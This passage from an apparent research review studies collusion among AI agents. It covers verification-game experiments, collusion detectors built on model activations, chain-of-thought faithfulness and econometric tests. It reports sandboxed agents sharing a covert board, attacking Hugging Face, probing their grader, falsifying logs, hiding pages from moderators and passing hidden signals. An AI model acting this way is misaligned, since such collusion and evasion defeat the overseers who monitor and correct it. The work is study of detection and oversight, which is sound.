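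| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Both agents' memory wiped, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents kept accepting each other's work after the reward that had produced this behavior ended, even in the nine histories that began with an explicit agreement. If Bob's work is right 90 percent of the time, the penalty lowers Alice's average payoff from accepting to −1, while rejecting earns her 1. The penalty is a weaker test than it looks, because a two-point difference is hard to detect in four episodes, especially when nobody explains it.

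When Cahyono replaced one agent with a fresh copy and stopped the reward, mutual acceptance disappeared at once because the newcomer never accepted unverified work. The agent that kept its memory still accepted such work from its new partner in 73 percent of verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent for DeepSeek and 56 percent for Gemini. The loss of mutual acceptance therefore only superficially resembles the collapse of high prices among rematched Q-learners.

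Cahyono concludes that the remaining agent had come to treat summaries as sufficient evidence, whoever its partner was. An agent that accepted work only in return for acceptance should have stopped when the newcomer rejected its work. However, stopping the reward also removed the review from which agents learned whether their partner's verdict had been correct, so the remaining agent may not have known about the rejections. The partner did have some influence, since GPT-6-Luna agents accepted 73 percent of the time, down from 88 percent with their old partners, and Gemini agents accepted 56 percent of the time, down from 100 percent.

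Three more tests support the idea of a learned belief. In one, Cahyono told the remaining GPT-6-Luna agents that their partner was new and remembered nothing. They accepted in 106 of 146 verdicts, compared with 107 of 146 without this message, and none of their stated reasons mentioned the replacement.

The other two tests, also on GPT-6-Luna, measured whether agents would do favours for their partners. In one, an auditor asked each agent whether it had received the complete log, and its partner lost 10 points if it honestly answered "no". Colluding agents gave 60 answers and never lied. In the second, Bob admitted that his work might be wrong, reminded Alice that he had accepted hers, and asked her to return the favour. Alice accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases. If the agents were bound by an exchange of favours, we would expect them to have helped their partners more often.

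When the reward stayed in place, pairs often returned to accepting each other's work after one agent was replaced. Within five episodes, 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced agent had accepted each other's work twice, compared with 2 of 15 pairs of fresh agents. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. All DeepSeek pairs accepted each other's work twice, with or without an experienced agent. The behaviour also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer ran on a different model.

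Both agents accepted more often when one was experienced, mostly because only one more agent had to learn to accept, so the experienced agent need not have persuaded the newcomer. Fresh GPT-6-Luna agents accepted 31 percent of the time, so if they decided independently, both would accept in about 10 percent of episodes. The observed rate was 12 percent. When an experienced agent was paired with a newcomer, they accepted 75 and 40 percent of the time, so independent decisions would lead both to accept in 30 percent of episodes. The observed rate was 33 percent. Gemini is the exception, because its newcomers accepted 49 percent of the time beside an experienced agent and 22 percent in fresh pairs.

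### Where the behaviour is stored

Wiping the agents' memory left the models unchanged, and all of the agents went back to rejecting. Mutual acceptance was therefore stored in the transcript and was not a shared default that the models brought to the game. The models may still share a tendency to learn mutual acceptance from this reward.

Removing past messages from the transcript reduced mutual acceptance to zero for GPT-6-Luna and to 45 percent for Gemini, but it stayed at 100 percent for DeepSeek. Removing the private reflections made little difference in any of the models. In a small follow-up, five GPT-6-Luna pairs had only their last five episodes in memory after the reward stopped. They accepted less often as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, and not at all from the fifth episode onwards. Pairs with full memory kept accepting. The agents were relying on the record of earlier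 rewards, and their later unrewarded acceptances were not enough to sustain the behavior.

Agents might just repeat their past behavior, so Cahyono also cut histories off before the first mutual acceptance, leaving mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow summaries. Of the first 90 verdicts, 88 were acceptances. In another test, he planted faults in Bob's work and told colluding agents that complete logs now fit in a message. Alice accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases. The agents followed a rule once they could satisfy it, as one would expect if they had learned a workaround for a broken procedure.

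The persistence may be specific to the code-checking task. When GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead, telling them that the reward had stopped nearly ended mutual acceptance, which occurred in 4 percent of episodes (1 of 25), compared with 56 percent on code. Cahyono also studied only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, and pairs that took longer to start might stop more easily.

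### Why the market pilots failed

Cahyono tried the same design in two markets and got no usable test from either. The first was the two-seller market of Fish and colleagues, with GPT-6-Luna playing both sellers. Prices counted as collusive if they were between 1.70 (halfway from the competitive to the monopoly price) and about 2.32 (20 percent above the monopoly price). Three of five markets reached that range. Both sellers priced within it in all 30 periods when neither was replaced, but in only 9 of 30 after one was replaced and 1 of 30 after both were.

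The fresh sellers opened near the highest price they had seen mentioned, which was above the monopoly price. They therefore left the range by charging more, which is not evidence that replacing sellers breaks up collusion. In the second pilot, an auction with five buyers and five sellers, every price stayed the same for ten hours under every change. Sellers whose memory had been wiped read the public record of trades and matched the prices in it. Each seller sold at most one lot an hour, so none could gain by undercutting.

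The verification game works because fresh agents reject, which gives the experimenter a baseline. In these markets, fresh agents did not price competitively, so Cahyono could not tell whether high prices persisted because of collusion or inertia.

### Plans that agents do not carry out

An agreement in the transcript may also never be put into practice. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measured words and actions separately, in tasks where groups of agents scheduled meetings, divided up software work or transferred hospital patients. The agents first discussed what to do and then acted once. Because the experimenters knew how each outcome scored, they could calculate *regret*, the shortfall from the best cooperative result:

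$$\text{regret}=F(x^*)-F(\tilde x)$$

Here $F$ is the group's total score, $x^*$ the best joint choice and $\tilde x$ the choice the agents made. If the best schedule scores 10 and the agents' schedule scores 8, regret is 2.

Regret alone can't distinguish collusion from incompetence, so Nakamura and colleagues also calculated how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own action. The *coalition advantage* is the outsiders' average potential gain minus the suspected colluders'. It is positive when the suspected colluders came closer, on average, to their own best outcomes than the outsiders did. Separately, a language model read the messages and scored them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

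The two measures often disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues use "collusion on paper" for cases where agents plan to collude but mostly act in ways that don't further the plan. Some coalitions lacked the means to carry out their plans, so the agents had not necessarily changed their minds. In the hospital task, experimenters told coalitions to pursue their own reward without lowering the group's. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies ended with an average regret of 0.02 to 0.08 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.20 to 0.32 for coalitions of ordinary departments.

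The opposite case, where actions favour a coalition but the messages look innocent, is harder to establish. Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel, without telling them to collude, and compared them with groups that had only a public one. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, while the score for suspicious messages rose by a point or more in only two models. But if the channel had no effect, about half the models would still show a rise by chance, and 11 or more would do so about one time in three. When experimenters told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models, which would happen by chance about one time in a hundred.

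A private channel also gives two agents more room to communicate, as Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge. In one message on such a channel, an agent told its partner which task it was taking and suggested avoiding duplicates, as a good colleague would. Giving the same pair an extra *public* channel would separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more communication. The agents also acted only once, so no agent could have punished its partner for breaking a promise.

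### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

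Similar behaviour by so many agents could have come from a shared default. About 95 percent of them were copies of one research model, and many had a task they could not complete as instructed. They typically began looking for ways to cheat before they detected other agents, so the board does not explain why they started. 1,200 agents cheating separately would not have been joint action.

The replies and the reuse of work are much better evidence. Agents asked each other questions by name and got specific answers. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. In the attack, one agent asked whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face. Another found some, posted them, and the next day found a way to extract data. A third agent reproduced the method and shared it. The share of the board's active agents taking part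 then rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent.

The agents could learn some things only through the board. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could never see how the grading worked. Several agents arranged for information about the grading to reach the others after their own runs had ended. They had nothing to gain from this, and it put their own results at some risk. About half a dozen agents gave technical help to the one whose attempt revealed part of the grading command.

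Agents' private reasoning helps distinguish copying from independent invention. On July 9, an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea while trying to deal with an overcrowded board, and in its reasoning it treated the idea as new. Later, an agent looked at another agent's mailbox seven minutes after it appeared and noted that it would adopt the new convention. Someone who read only the messages would see all three cases as one custom spreading.

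Little of this was strategic coordination in the strict sense. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades, such as an offer to keep a process running for another agent in return for the same. They didn't notice any free-riding, which groups normally need a threat of retaliation to prevent. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 mentioned wanting information about the grader or access to it, and 21 mentioned helping peers, empowering the group or reciprocity. An AI model sorted these motives, and the investigators did not check its work carefully.

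Agents put pressure on each other. One had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then tried to postpone it. Another urged it to keep its word, arguing that its score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds, but did not threaten a penalty. The first agent seems to have agreed, citing fairness among its reasons. Training may have contributed to this willingness. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, but the investigators' terms did not cover whether that training played a part.

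The board also had consent procedures, which agents sometimes followed only in form. One agent waited for a missing colleague, announced a countdown, and acted only when nobody objected. Another proposed a riskier action, invited vetoes, and went ahead after about 40 seconds. Both left a record of a consultation with no objections.

The logs are unreliable in places. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained actions agents had falsified, although the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. Agents also occasionally posted under another agent's name by mistake, and some began signing messages cryptographically to prevent this. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent of the agents, to read much of them. It made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of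 view of the agents in the transcripts.

### The wiki

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and two colleagues, all from outside OpenAI, found a second group of agents and reported it in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (September 2026). Agents with timed web-research tasks had been leaving each other answers on a dormant German wiki. Ars Technica reported 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks (*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, 2026). The agents chose their own names, so 3,700 is not a count of agents.

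Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports that the first links appeared on May 24 and that a human moderator cleared them on June 2. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. On June 19 they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies whose names began with ZZZ, and one agent posted a notice about where to look if a page vanished. The notice shows that this agent expected others to look for missing pages and adapted to help them.

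A public record like the wiki supports weaker conclusions than the Hugging Face transcripts do. Other agents could read an answer posted there, but the post alone doesn't show that any of them used it. A later post that builds on the answer, or repeats a distinctive mistake in it, would be better evidence of use. Two posts with the same correct answer could come from agents that worked separately.

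It is also unclear how the agents came to use the same site. Willison suggests that the model may have learned of the site during training, because the agents were apparently still in training when they used it. If so, each agent could have gone there without being told by another, and the site would be a shared default even though the exchanges on it were joint action. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers later found activity on 12 more websites, dating from both before and after the original period. Byrd told Fortune that the agents had tried many venues and approaches. They are therefore less likely to have memorised a single address, but they may still have learned what kind of site to look for.

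### What a rerun could settle

The logs show that agents used each other's work, but they cannot show how many would have cheated as much, or attacked Hugging Face, without the board. It is similarly unclear how the agents came to share one false belief. They found a way to produce the answers the test required, but held back because they thought the grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them, a check OpenAI did not run. The belief came from a published paper about the test, and the agents also repeated it to each other on the board. Each might have reached the same conclusion alone from the paper, or a few might have misled the rest.

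Cahyono's save-and-branch design could separate these possibilities. Experimenters would save an agent's state just before it first saw the board, then resume it many times in a contained copy of the test. The board would be live in some runs, missing in others, and in the rest a frozen copy that the agent could read but nobody would answer. If agents without a board made the same mistake about the grader as often as agents with one, messages would not be needed to explain it. A difference between the live and frozen boards would come from replies, assignments and pressure rather than from information that any agent could read. Resuming single agents would not capture how a group develops, so experimenters would also need to run whole groups with and without the board.

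A faithful rerun may no longer be possible. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the agents, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

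## Evidence from inside the models

Logs record what agents wrote and did, but not what each agent expected the others to do. Experimenters can read a frozen Q-learner's whole decision rule from a table. A language model has no such table, but researchers who can run the model themselves can record its *activations*, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text.

If a seller keeps its price high because it expects retaliation, its activations should contain information about the rival and how the rival would respond to a price cut. If the sellers have a joint plan, the activations should contain that too. Editing this information should change the price. A seller that keeps its price high only because it has never tried a cut doesn't need any of this information.

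Researchers usually read activations with a *linear probe*, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. They choose the weights using examples with known labels, such as colluding and honest agents. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. An AI seller that has just read its rival's price will have that price somewhere in its activations, whether or not it affects the next decision. To test whether it does, researchers have to edit the activations while the model runs and see whether its action changes.

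### From one agent's score to a verdict on the group

Rose and colleagues built HELIOS, a framework for detecting collusion from activations, and a benchmark called NARCBench to test it. The benchmark's Core tier has 50 scenarios in which a committee of four copies of one model votes between two options. In the collusion version, two agents have secret instructions to push the worse option, and they confer privately before the discussion. In the control version, all four have honest instructions and nobody confers privately beforehand. Rose and colleagues dropped the scenarios in which the colluders did not carry out the plan, which left 36 for training.

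The trained probe gives each agent a score, and a monitor that doesn't know who might be colluding has to combine the scores. HELIOS does this by comparing two likelihoods: how probable the scores are if some subgroup colludes, and how probable they are if nobody does. Because the subgroup is unknown, the *generalised likelihood-ratio test* uses whichever subgroup fits best. Suppose that exactly two of four agents collude, that scores vary independently with a normal distribution, and that colluding raises a score by some unknown amount. The test then depends only on the gap between the two highest scores and the two lowest:

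$$S=\frac{s_1+s_2}{2}-\frac{s_3+s_4}{2},\qquad \log\Lambda=\frac{S^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Here $s_1$ is the highest score, $s_4$ the lowest, $\sigma$ the usual spread of scores and $\Lambda$ the likelihood ratio. If the scores are 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and $\sigma$ is 1, the gap is 2.5, and the scores are about 23 times as probable with the best-fitting pair of colluders as with none. The alarm threshold has to account for the test using the scores to choose the pair. Even four honest agents would have an average gap of about 1.3, because two of them always score higher than the other two.

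If only one colluder shows a detectable signal, the highest single score detects collusion better than the gap. Rose and colleagues know of no rule that is best for every group size and signal strength, so they compared five. They measured how often a random collusion run scored higher than a random control run (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They trained on Core and tested on the other two tiers without retraining.

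| Tier | What the colluders do | AUROC of the best rule, across four models |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Steer a committee's vote | 1.00 |
| Transfer | Sabotage or slant other work, such as code reviews and news stories | 0.72 to 0.93 |
| Stego | Pass hidden information through ordinary conversation in a card game | 0.99 to 1.00 |

A monitor's rule would have to be chosen in advance, and the choice can matter a great deal. On the hidden-signal task, the smallest model's AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.99 across the five rules. A rule with a high AUROC can still miss most collusion runs when the threshold allows few false alarms. On Llama 3.1 70B, with a threshold that flagged 1 percent of control runs, the best rule caught only 38 percent of collusion runs in the Transfer tier.

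Reading the conversation worked less well on the hidden-signal task unless the reader knew what to look for. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 caught 11 of 20 collusion runs after seeing examples from the committee task, the same kind of data the probes were trained on. It caught all 20 after seeing examples of similar hidden signals, and it raised no false alarms in either case.

### Collusion that nobody asked for

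The colluders in NARCBench had instructions to collude. To see whether the probes would also work without such instructions, Rose and colleagues ran a game from Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which two agents review each other's work but cannot send enough evidence to verify it. They labelled an episode collusive if at least one agent colluded, which was true of 229 of the 480 episodes. Three of the five rules did no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73.

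The agents mentioned the coordination in only 2 of the 229 episodes, according to an AI model that read their justifications and reflections. They could have hidden a plan or had none. Rose and colleagues leave open whether the agents colluded deliberately or just showed poor judgement. Cahyono's experiments with a shorter version of the game support the poor-judgement explanation, because agents kept accepting summaries as sufficient evidence even from new partners. An agent that believes summaries are good enough has nothing to conceal, so a probe trained on agents with orders to deceive might find nothing.

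Rose and colleagues also tried to recreate part of the Hugging Face incident, but in 1,152 runs only four agents shared a solution on the message board, too few to measure how well the probes work.

### The J-space

A probe's score does not explain what it has detected. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, used a method that turns activations into words. The *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimates how a small change in an intermediate layer would affect the final layer:

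$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the average covers many texts and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ converts it to the final layer's representation, which the model's output step uses to score every word. Ranking the words by score gives a list of those the model is disposed to produce, including words it never writes. The *J-space* is the set of activations that can be formed by combining a small number of these word directions.

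Molinari and Bettineschi read the internal state of DeepSeek-V4-Flash just before each agent replied in the committee scenarios. Words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse appeared for 86 of 100 colluders, and for 33 of 100 when the same agents had honest instructions. In 35 of 50 collusion runs, the two colluders shared one of these words and neither honest agent had it. A pair like this appeared in 4 of 50 control runs.

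These gaps probably overstate how well the words identify collusion, because Molinari and Bettineschi chose words that were unusually common in the colluders' readouts. The colluders had also just read instructions to mislead the committee, so some of the words may echo those instructions. Words of remorse seem harder to explain this way, and they appeared for 51 colluders but only 3 of their honest counterparts. However, the remorse list includes "apologies" and the Chinese for "sorry", which models also often use to begin a refusal, so the model may have been inclined to refuse the instructions.

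The causal evidence comes from the hidden-signal task. Molinari and Bettineschi swapped the strengths of two words in the receiving agent's activations, one for a favourable state of the game and one for an unfavourable one. They did not edit the final position, so they never changed the answer directly. The share of unfavourable rounds that the receiver read as favourable rose from 2 percent to 30 percent with an exact swap, and to 57 percent with a slightly stronger one. Swapping random pairs of words at the higher strength had no such effect.

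The receiver therefore used this representation to decode the signal. But the exchange did not work in reverse, as it never made a favourable round look unfavourable. The test also measured the count the receiver was about to write in a private note, not its bet. Even a perfect result would show how an agent told to collude reads its partner's signal, but not that it cooperates because of how its partner would respond if it deviated.

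### Finding the pair without labels

Molinari and Bettineschi also built a detector, J-PACT, that needs no labelled examples of collusion. It looks for words that two agents share more strongly with each other than with the rest of the group. In a group of four, the score of agents $i$ and $j$ for a given word is

$$r_{ij}=\max\left(0,\;g_{ij}-\tfrac14\sum_{k}\left(g_{ik}+g_{jk}\right)\right),\qquad g_{ij}=\sqrt{z_i z_j}$$

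where $z_i$ is the word's share of agent $i$'s readout and $k$ runs over the two other agents. If a word makes up 20 percent of the readouts of A and B and is absent from the others, the pair scores 0.2. If it makes up 20 percent of all four readouts, every pair scores zero. A default that all copies share therefore cancels out, which makes this a better design for telling coordination from common training than simply measuring how similar agents are.

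Across four models, J-PACT averaged an AUROC of 0.92 on Core and 0.99 on the hidden-signal task, close to the labelled probes. On Transfer it was at chance (0.52). Agents there have different roles, so two honest agents with related jobs may share words that the others lack. With four agents, J-PACT also cannot separate the colluding pair from the other two, because each pair is the other's comparison group.

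### What the honest examples leave out

Shared weights alone cannot explain these detection results, because the colluders and the honest agents are copies of the same model, and honest copies can vote the same way too. But unlike the honest agents, the colluders have instructions to deceive, something to conceal, and a partner they conferred with. A detector could be responding to any of these.

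To guard against simpler shortcuts, Rose and colleagues varied the agents' names and tone, made some honest agents forceful, and gave all four agents the same final request. They also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. This shows that the method does not find differences between just any two groups. But because the check used only honest agents, it cannot show that the main probe detects coordination rather than deception. And although the final request was identical, each agent's secret instructions came earlier in the same text and could still affect its activations.

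Suppose one agent lies for its own reasons and scores 3, while the other three score 0. The rule based on the highest score gives 3, and the rule based on the gap gives 1.5. Either rule could flag collusion, although the liar has no partner.

A related weakness is that the labels could count two agents as colluders if they talked and then each made the same bad choice independently. Rose and colleagues would ideally count agents as colluding only if removing a message between them would have stopped the harmful action. They dropped this condition because checking it requires rerunning the episode without the message, which is not always possible.

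Better comparison groups would match the colluders in everything except the feature of interest:

| Comparison group | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|
| One agent told to deceive, with no partner | The detector responds to deception |
| Two agents that confer privately about legitimate work | It responds to private contact or shared information |
| Copies that separately choose the same harmful option | It responds to a shared default |
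| Sellers that keep a high price although they know their rivals cannot react | It responds to the high price and not to expected retaliation |

NARCBench's control runs do not provide these comparisons. The last two matter most for tacit coordination, where agents may have no secret instructions and nothing to hide.

### Expected responses in repeated games

Studies of repeated games are more relevant to reciprocity. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained probes to estimate an opponent's strategy from the activations of three open-weight models. The probes' estimates were more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked about the opponent.

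A probe might do the inference itself instead of reading the result from the model, so the same kind of probe was also trained on the raw history of play. This second probe did nearly as well as the first at estimating the opponent's strategy, which is close to how often the opponent had chosen each action. It was near chance at identifying the opponent's type, which takes more than counting, so the models had probably worked out something about the type themselves.

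The models made little use of their beliefs about their opponents. Editing their activations towards a particular belief changed their actions only weakly, and acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have improved their payoffs in about 95 percent of games. An accurate internal representation of a rival is therefore weak evidence that the representation determines a model's actions. Many of the opponents also followed fixed strategies with no memory, so they could not retaliate.

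*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) included opponents that could react to the model's moves. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model played 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each lasting 30 rounds. Each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0. The prompt gave a 70 percent chance of another round. At those odds, always cooperating with a tit-for-tat opponent earns 10 points on average, and always defecting earns about 7.3. Against an opponent that always cooperates, defecting is best. A model that takes account of its opponent's reactions should therefore play differently against the two.

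Tirapongprasert and colleagues interrupted the model's written reasoning after every sentence and had it identify its opponent and choose an action. Against an opponent that always cooperated, the model usually settled on who it was facing about 40 percent of the way through its reasoning, and on its action only near the end. Changes in its belief about the opponent predicted later changes in its choice of action better than the reverse. When it recognised a tit-for-tat opponent, it tended to cooperate.

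But the model often failed to recognise tit-for-tat. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly identified its opponent as one that always defects. Its probability of cooperating with tit-for-tat fell from 0.71 before reasoning to 0.35 afterwards. Someone who saw only the defections might conclude that the model was punishing its opponent, when it had wrongly predicted how the opponent would respond to cooperation.

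The Jacobian lens gave a less clear result. Tirapongprasert and colleagues divided each round's reasoning into segments and counted those in which punishment words appeared in the readouts:

| Opponent | Can it retaliate? | Segments with punishment words |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 74% |
| Tit-for-tat | Yes | 70% |
| Grim trigger | Yes | 68% |
| Always cooperates | No | 59% |
| Always defects | No | 56% |

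These words are most common against an opponent that chooses at random, which should not happen if they reflect a correct expectation of retaliation. Tirapongprasert and colleagues suggest that unpredictable behaviour provokes thoughts of punishment. They did not edit the activations, so the words may have had no effect on the model's choice.

Good play alone doesn't show that a model anticipates its opponent. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) recommends testing models against opponents that look alike on simple cues, but against which a player that predicts its opponent's moves would act differently from one that only reacts to them.

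For pricing, the most direct test would combine these methods. Researchers could train a probe to distinguish markets where rivals retaliate against price cuts from those where they don't, then edit a seller's expectation of retaliation while leaving the prompt and price history unchanged. If the seller started undercutting, and random edits of the same size had no effect, then expected retaliation had helped keep its price up. An unchanged price would be weaker evidence against that explanation, because the probe might have found information the seller doesn't use. None of these studies ran this test on pricing agents.

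### What stated reasoning can show

Many language models write out their reasoning before acting, and this text is much easier to obtain than activations. Researchers call it *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two ways the prompt can affect the answer, through the written reasoning or through a shortcut that bypasses it. The text can contain everything needed to predict the answer even if the model would have given the same answer without it.

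Experimenters often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by inserting a hint into the prompt and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found reasoning models mentioned such hints less than 20 percent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) cautions that faithfulness about inserted hints is narrower than faithfulness in ordinary reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes recent work as showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

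A model's written reasoning can affect its action and still leave things out. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, reasoning changed what the model did, and its choice usually wasn't settled until the end of the text. But in about 71 percent of rounds, punishment words appeared in the readouts and not in the text.

Lee and Park tested pricing agents based on nine language models. They compared the causal links each seller mentioned, such as its rival's price affecting its own, with the links they inferred from the market data. The model with the highest prices described its cooperative intent accurately but scored poorly on this comparison. In markets with three sellers, GPT-5's stated links matched the inferred ones best, but its prices were still above the competitive level.

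The most collusive model's low score may partly reflect the method. Lee and Park inferred a link when past values of one quantity helped predict another. If two sellers hold their prices constant because each expects retaliation, neither price predicts the other, and the method finds no link. A seller's correct explanation that it set its price because of the threat of retaliation would then look unfaithful. GPT-5's good match is also coarse, because three sellers' prices can have only six links among them.

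*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) provides evidence that agents' written reasoning may not reveal large differences in their behaviour. Researchers steered DeepSeek-R1 pricing agents towards either extremely collusive or highly competitive behaviour, and another language model could not tell the difference from their reasoning. The test used only one model as a reader, and the agents were artificially steered, but it shows that agents can set very high prices while their reasoning looks innocuous.

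Text about cooperation is no more conclusive. Fish and colleagues showed that changing a seller's written plan can change its price, but a model may still write about cooperation because such language is common in its training data, while its price comes from a default. It may also hold its price to avoid retaliation and write only that the last cut was unprofitable. In Lee's markets, Claude sellers kept prices high while rarely mentioning price wars. Keppo and colleagues point out that the same uncertainty applies to executives, whose coordination may come from strategic reasoning or habits learned through experience.

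A seller's activations can help test whether its written explanations are accurate. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many separate features, to compare the features a model uses when it answers with those it uses when it explains itself. Researchers can then remove a feature and see what changes. If removing the feature for expected retaliation lowered a seller's price but left its explanation the same, the explanation would be a poor guide to why the price had been high.

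## Market data: what econometrics can identify

Economists and regulators who study real markets rarely have the access to a program that they would need to read its activations. They usually work with prices, and sometimes with costs and sales. Prices that move together are the most visible sign of coordination in such data, but the prices of sellers who ignore each other also move together when, for example, wholesale costs rise.

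The reflection problem, which the economist Charles Manski named in 1993, is the difficulty of telling why members of a group behave alike. They may be responding to each other, have similar characteristics, or face the same shocks. Manski compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move together without knowing how mirrors work. The movements alone don't reveal which causes the other.

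### One correlation, several causes

Suppose two sellers each set a price equal to a shared cost plus a constant markup and independent noise. The cost has a variance of 4 and each seller's noise has a variance of 1. Each price then has a variance of 5, of which 4 is shared, so the prices have a correlation of 0.8 even though neither seller responds to the other. If an analyst knows the cost and subtracts it from both prices, only the independent noise still varies, so the correlation disappears.

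Now suppose both sellers license the same forecasting model, which adds the same signal $s$ to both prices:

$$p_1=c+s+e_1,\qquad p_2=c+s+e_2$$

The analyst can't observe the signal, which has a variance of 1. After the analyst subtracts the cost, the remainder of each price has a variance of 2, of which 1 comes from the shared signal. The two sellers' remainders therefore have a correlation of 0.5, although neither seller responds to the other.

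Responses could produce the same figures. Let $r$ be a seller's price minus the cost, and suppose each seller partly follows the other:

$$r_1=b\,r_2+e_1,\qquad r_2=b\,r_1+e_2$$

The correlation between $r_1$ and $r_2$ is $2b/(1+b^2)$, which equals 0.5 when $b$ is about 0.27. If the noise in this market has a variance of 1.6, the variances also match those of the shared-signal market. With normally distributed noise, no amount of data on prices and the common cost could then distinguish the two markets. Minute-by-minute data would help a little, because a response has to come after the change that caused it. But a signal that reached one seller before the other would also make one price lead the other.

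A shock that raised only the first seller's cost would distinguish the two markets. The second seller's price would stay the same in the shared-signal market, but in the other it would rise by about 27 cents for each dollar the first seller's price rose. That increase wouldn't establish collusion, because competing sellers of similar products normally raise their prices when a rival does.

A shared signal can also be a strategic choice. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models two firms choosing algorithms that predict what each customer will pay. In the model, a firm sometimes rejects the most accurate algorithm for one whose predictions correlate more with its competitor's, which makes customers more likely to pay higher prices. The correlation can therefore result from the firms' choices even if their algorithms never respond to each other.

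### Tests for bid rigging

Economists faced the same problem with human cartels. In 2003, Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye proposed two tests for collusion in auctions where firms bid for contracts such as road repairs. A firm's cost depends partly on things an analyst can observe, such as its distance from the site.

*Conditional independence* means that once the analyst has accounted for observable costs, an unusually high bid from one firm does not predict an unusually high bid from another. *Exchangeability* means that a firm's bid depends on its rivals' costs but not on which rival has which cost. If one rival is 10 miles from the site and another is 50 miles away, swapping their distances should not change the firm's bid. Firms in a cartel would probably violate this condition, because they compete against outsiders but not against the member whose turn it is to win.

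Two honest firms with the same forecasting model would fail the first test, with a correlation of 0.5. They would still pass the second if the signal were unrelated to anyone's distance, so using both tests helps. But suppose the software vendor pools its clients' cost data. Each client's program then has more information about other clients' costs than about outsiders', and may respond to them more strongly. The clients would then fail both tests, even if every program maximised only its own client's profit.

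Colluding programs could also pass both tests. If two programs hold a fixed high price because each would punish a cut by the other, and each adds a little independent noise, their prices won't be correlated or respond unusually to anyone's costs.

### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence on pricing software in a real market comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that in markets with two or three stations, margins (retail price minus wholesale price and taxes) rose only if all the stations adopted the software.

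Assad and colleagues had no list of which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Their 2021 working paper used three markers, which were the number of price changes per day, their average size, and how quickly the station responded to a nearby rival. For each marker, they found the week that best divided a station's record into two different patterns. If the breaks in two markers fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. Stations with a break in the number of changes went from an average of six a day to nine, and those with a break in response time went from an average of 64 minutes to 54. Over half of the adoptions fell in the spring or summer of 2017, when the software reportedly became widely available.

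Adopters differed from other stations even before adopting. They faced more competition, for example, so simply comparing margins would be misleading. Assad and colleagues used an *instrument*, something that affects whether a station adopts but is assumed to affect its margin in no other way. Their instrument was the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted, since support from headquarters makes adoption cheaper. The method would fail if a brand introduced the software along with another change, such as a new discount policy.

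The average margin was about 8.3 cents per litre. The working paper gives these estimates of how much it changed:

| Who adopted | Change in margin (cents per litre) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
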